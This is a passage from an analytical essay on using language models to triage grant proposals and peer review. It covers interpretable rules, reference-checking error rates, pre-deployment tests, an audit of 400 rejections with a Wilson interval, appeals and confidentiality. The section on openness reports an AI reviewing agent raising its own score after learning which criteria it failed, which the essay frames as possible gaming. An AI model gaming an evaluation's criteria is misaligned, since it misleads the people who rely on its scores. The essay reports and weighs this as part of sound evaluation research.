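The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid the problem by using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. She also disputes the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate. One of her examples is a short list of rules that uses a person's age, sex and previous offences to predict whether they will be arrested again. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American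 courts have used.

Rudin's case is strongest for data that already come as a table of meaningful columns. A research proposal is thousands of words of text, so somebody has to fill in columns such as "importance of the question" before applying a list of rules to it. If a language model fills them in, the inputs are opaque even though the rules are transparent. Using only columns that a simple program could fill in, such as the number of references, would make the whole process transparent, but it would be a very bad way to judge research.

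Part of her proposal could still work if the language model extracts only facts. It could record the number of study sites, whether there is a control group and what the fieldwork costs, and published rules could determine the result from those facts. The applicants could correct any wrong fact and recalculate the result themselves. Such rules would be too crude for choosing between good applications, but they might be adequate for finding incomplete ones.

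### Giving the model work that people can check

The model could also assist the evaluation without giving a verdict. In *How Should We Responsibly Adopt LLMs in the Peer Review Process?*, Choi, Yun and colleagues (2026) propose that models try to reproduce a paper's results, check its references and flag possible ethical problems, while people judge novelty and significance. For grants, Technopolis Group (2026), in *Governing AI-assisted evaluation in public innovation funding*, sees clear value in using AI to check formal eligibility, such as whether applications meet deadlines or have missing forms.

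Opacity matters much less for tasks like these. If a model claims that a reference doesn't exist, the author can send a link to it. But somebody has to check the claims, and there can be a lot of them. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested tools for detecting fabricated references and found that they wrongly flagged between 4% and 70% of genuine ones. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 91% of the fabricated references and wrongly flagged 15% of the genuine ones. If 100 of 10,000 references were fabricated, those rates would produce about 91 correct flags and about 1,500 false ones, so only about 6% of the flags would be right.

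In 2026, ICLR's checker flagged real references because authors had translated the foreign titles into English. ACL, a conference on computational linguistics, rejected more than 100 papers that it had already accepted because they cited nonexistent works. According to ACL, human experts confirmed every flag first. Part of the decision is still a matter of judgement. Kim and colleagues point out that venues haven't agreed on whether citing a real paper with the wrong venue counts as fabrication, and the answer changes which tool looks best.

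Contradictions are also useful for a machine to report, because an author can check both passages. The best system in *Beyond Imitation* found more than 70% of planted contradictions that affected a paper's main claims. On papers that their authors had withdrawn because of real errors, it identified the stated error only 16% of the time, or 26% under a looser standard for a match. Many of those papers were in mathematics and physics, outside the system's speciality, and the underlying model was Claude Sonnet 4, which is now old. Still, a clean report from such a system is only weak evidence that a paper is sound.

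Few of the judgements reviewers make are easy to check. Wang and colleagues list ten common criteria and think only one, completeness of reporting, can be verified relatively reliably at the time of the decision. Five others, including technical soundness, can be verified in part. They think no reliable answer is available for novelty, significance, fit with the venue and clarity. A venue that confined its model to checkable tasks would still need people to make the judgements that authors dispute most.

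### Testing before the first rejection

All of these measures except disclosure help mainly after someone has received a bad verdict. Baumann and colleagues want venues to show that a system works before it influences any decision. They say the system must preserve the variety of opinions among reviewers and prevent authors from raising their scores without improving the science, but that meeting these two conditions would not be enough.

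They argue that current systems fail both. To assess variety, they compared reviews of the same 60 papers and found that AI reviews resembled one another more than human reviews did, with an average similarity of 0.88 against 0.81. In the real ICLR reviews for 2026, machine-written reviews of different papers were also more alike than the rest, but only slightly (0.486 against 0.467). The similarity measure depends partly on wording, so some of the difference may be style. Their evidence on gaming, which comes from the rewriting experiment, is stronger, although a critic could reply that a clearer paper deserves a higher score. They looked at the edits and report that most were stylistic, and that many of the more substantive ones added interpretations that the results didn't support.

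Before a system is deployed, they would require tests of whether authors can manipulate it, evidence that it is accurate with an acceptable rate of false alarms, and publication of the instructions, the model versions and how the venue uses them. They don't say what rate would be acceptable, though they consider the 35% reported for some error-detection tools too high.

Some venues are running tests of this kind. In NeurIPS's *AI reviewing experiment*, reviewers work without a model, with one they can use freely, or with one that offers structured guidance, and area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which of these methods the reviewer used. The EMNLP conference shows authors AI reviews after the rebuttal period, so that they can't affect decisions, and asks how accurate the reviews are.

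An author can use a published test to challenge an evaluation without understanding the model. For example, a funder might promise to use a model to judge proposals only if fewer than 5% of its rejections are wrong. If an audit then found that 10% were wrong, rejected applicants could argue together that the funder had broken its own rule, and none of them would have to prove that their own proposal was good.

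### An audit of 400 rejections

Suppose a funder's model rejects 400 proposals. The funder picks 40 of them at random and gives them to reviewers who don't know the model's verdicts. The reviewers judge four of them fundable. The estimated error rate is 10%, which suggests that about 40 of the 400 were wrongly rejected.

With only four cases, the uncertainty is large. The usual formula, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives 0.7% to 19.3%, but it works badly for small counts. The Wilson interval is more reliable:

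(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.1, n = 40 and z = 1.96, the 95% confidence interval runs from 4% to 23%, so between 16 and 92 of the 400 proposals could plausibly be fundable. If the funder had re-reviewed 160 proposals and found 16 fundable, the interval would have been about 6% to 16%.

The interval accounts only for chance variation in the sample and assumes the new reviewers are right. If they mistakenly call 5% of weak proposals fundable, about two of the four would be mistakes. To allow for this, the funder could have a second group of reviewers read the same 40 and see how often the two groups agree.

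Future applicants gain a lot from such an audit. The funder might decide that a 10% error rate is too high and stop using the model, or lower the threshold so that it rejects fewer proposals. It could also look at what the four proposals had in common. The four applicants may get another chance if any money is left.

The flood-forecasting applicants probably gain nothing from the audit. Their proposal had a 90% chance of being left out of the sample. If it was left out, they know only that about one in ten proposals like theirs was fundable, which is no evidence that theirs was. About 36 of the 360 proposals that nobody has read are probably fundable, but the audit can't identify them and doesn't explain any of the scores.

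The funder could make the audit more useful to individuals by choosing proposals that are more likely to have been misjudged, such as those that narrowly missed the threshold or whose scores varied a lot between runs. It would then also have to keep a random sample, or weight the results, because the error rate among these proposals would not apply to the rest.

### What openness costs

Authors will write for the model if a judge's instructions are published, which is the usual objection to publishing them, but secrecy doesn't prevent this. Baumann and colleagues gave the rewriting model a paper and the AI review of that paper, and any rejected author who gets a machine review has both. More detailed feedback probably makes writing for the model easier. In *Autorubric* (2026), an AI agent that writes peer reviews raised its own score from 0.47 to 0.85 after getting feedback on which criteria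 it had failed. Whether that was improvement or gaming depends on how well the criteria measure what matters, and the same would be true of authors. A funder could reduce the risk of gaming by publishing its criteria before the round and its exact instructions afterwards.

Confidentiality is a more serious obstacle. Applicants can safely receive the record of their own evaluation, since they already know what is in their proposal. But if the judge compares proposals in pairs, the record of a lost comparison also contains another applicant's unpublished ideas. Checking a claim that the funder treated a similar proposal better would likewise require access to that proposal. An auditor bound to secrecy could examine these records and report the result to the applicants, who would then have to trust the auditor. Saved records can also leak, so the funder should delete them once the period for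 appeals and audits ends.

Appeals reduce the time that triage saves. If one person takes three hours to assess a proposal, a model that rejects 400 proposals saves 1,200 hours. An appeal to two fresh readers takes six hours, so 40 appeals would use 240 of the hours saved, and 200 would use them all. Many applicants would appeal because it takes them little effort.

The funder could limit appeals to factual mistakes in the review, which staff could check in a few minutes. That would be fair to an applicant whose budget the model had misread, but the flood-forecasting applicants would have no grounds for appeal, because every sentence in their review was true.

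The funder itself would have to look for rejected proposals whose scores depend on the institution's name. It could rerun each of the 400 rejected proposals twenty times with a different institution's name. These 8,000 reviews would cost under $8,000 at the price AAAI paid for its AI reviews, which was less than $1 each. Any proposal whose average score crossed the threshold would go to a human reader without an appeal, including the flood-forecasting proposal, which averaged 2 under one name and 5 under another.
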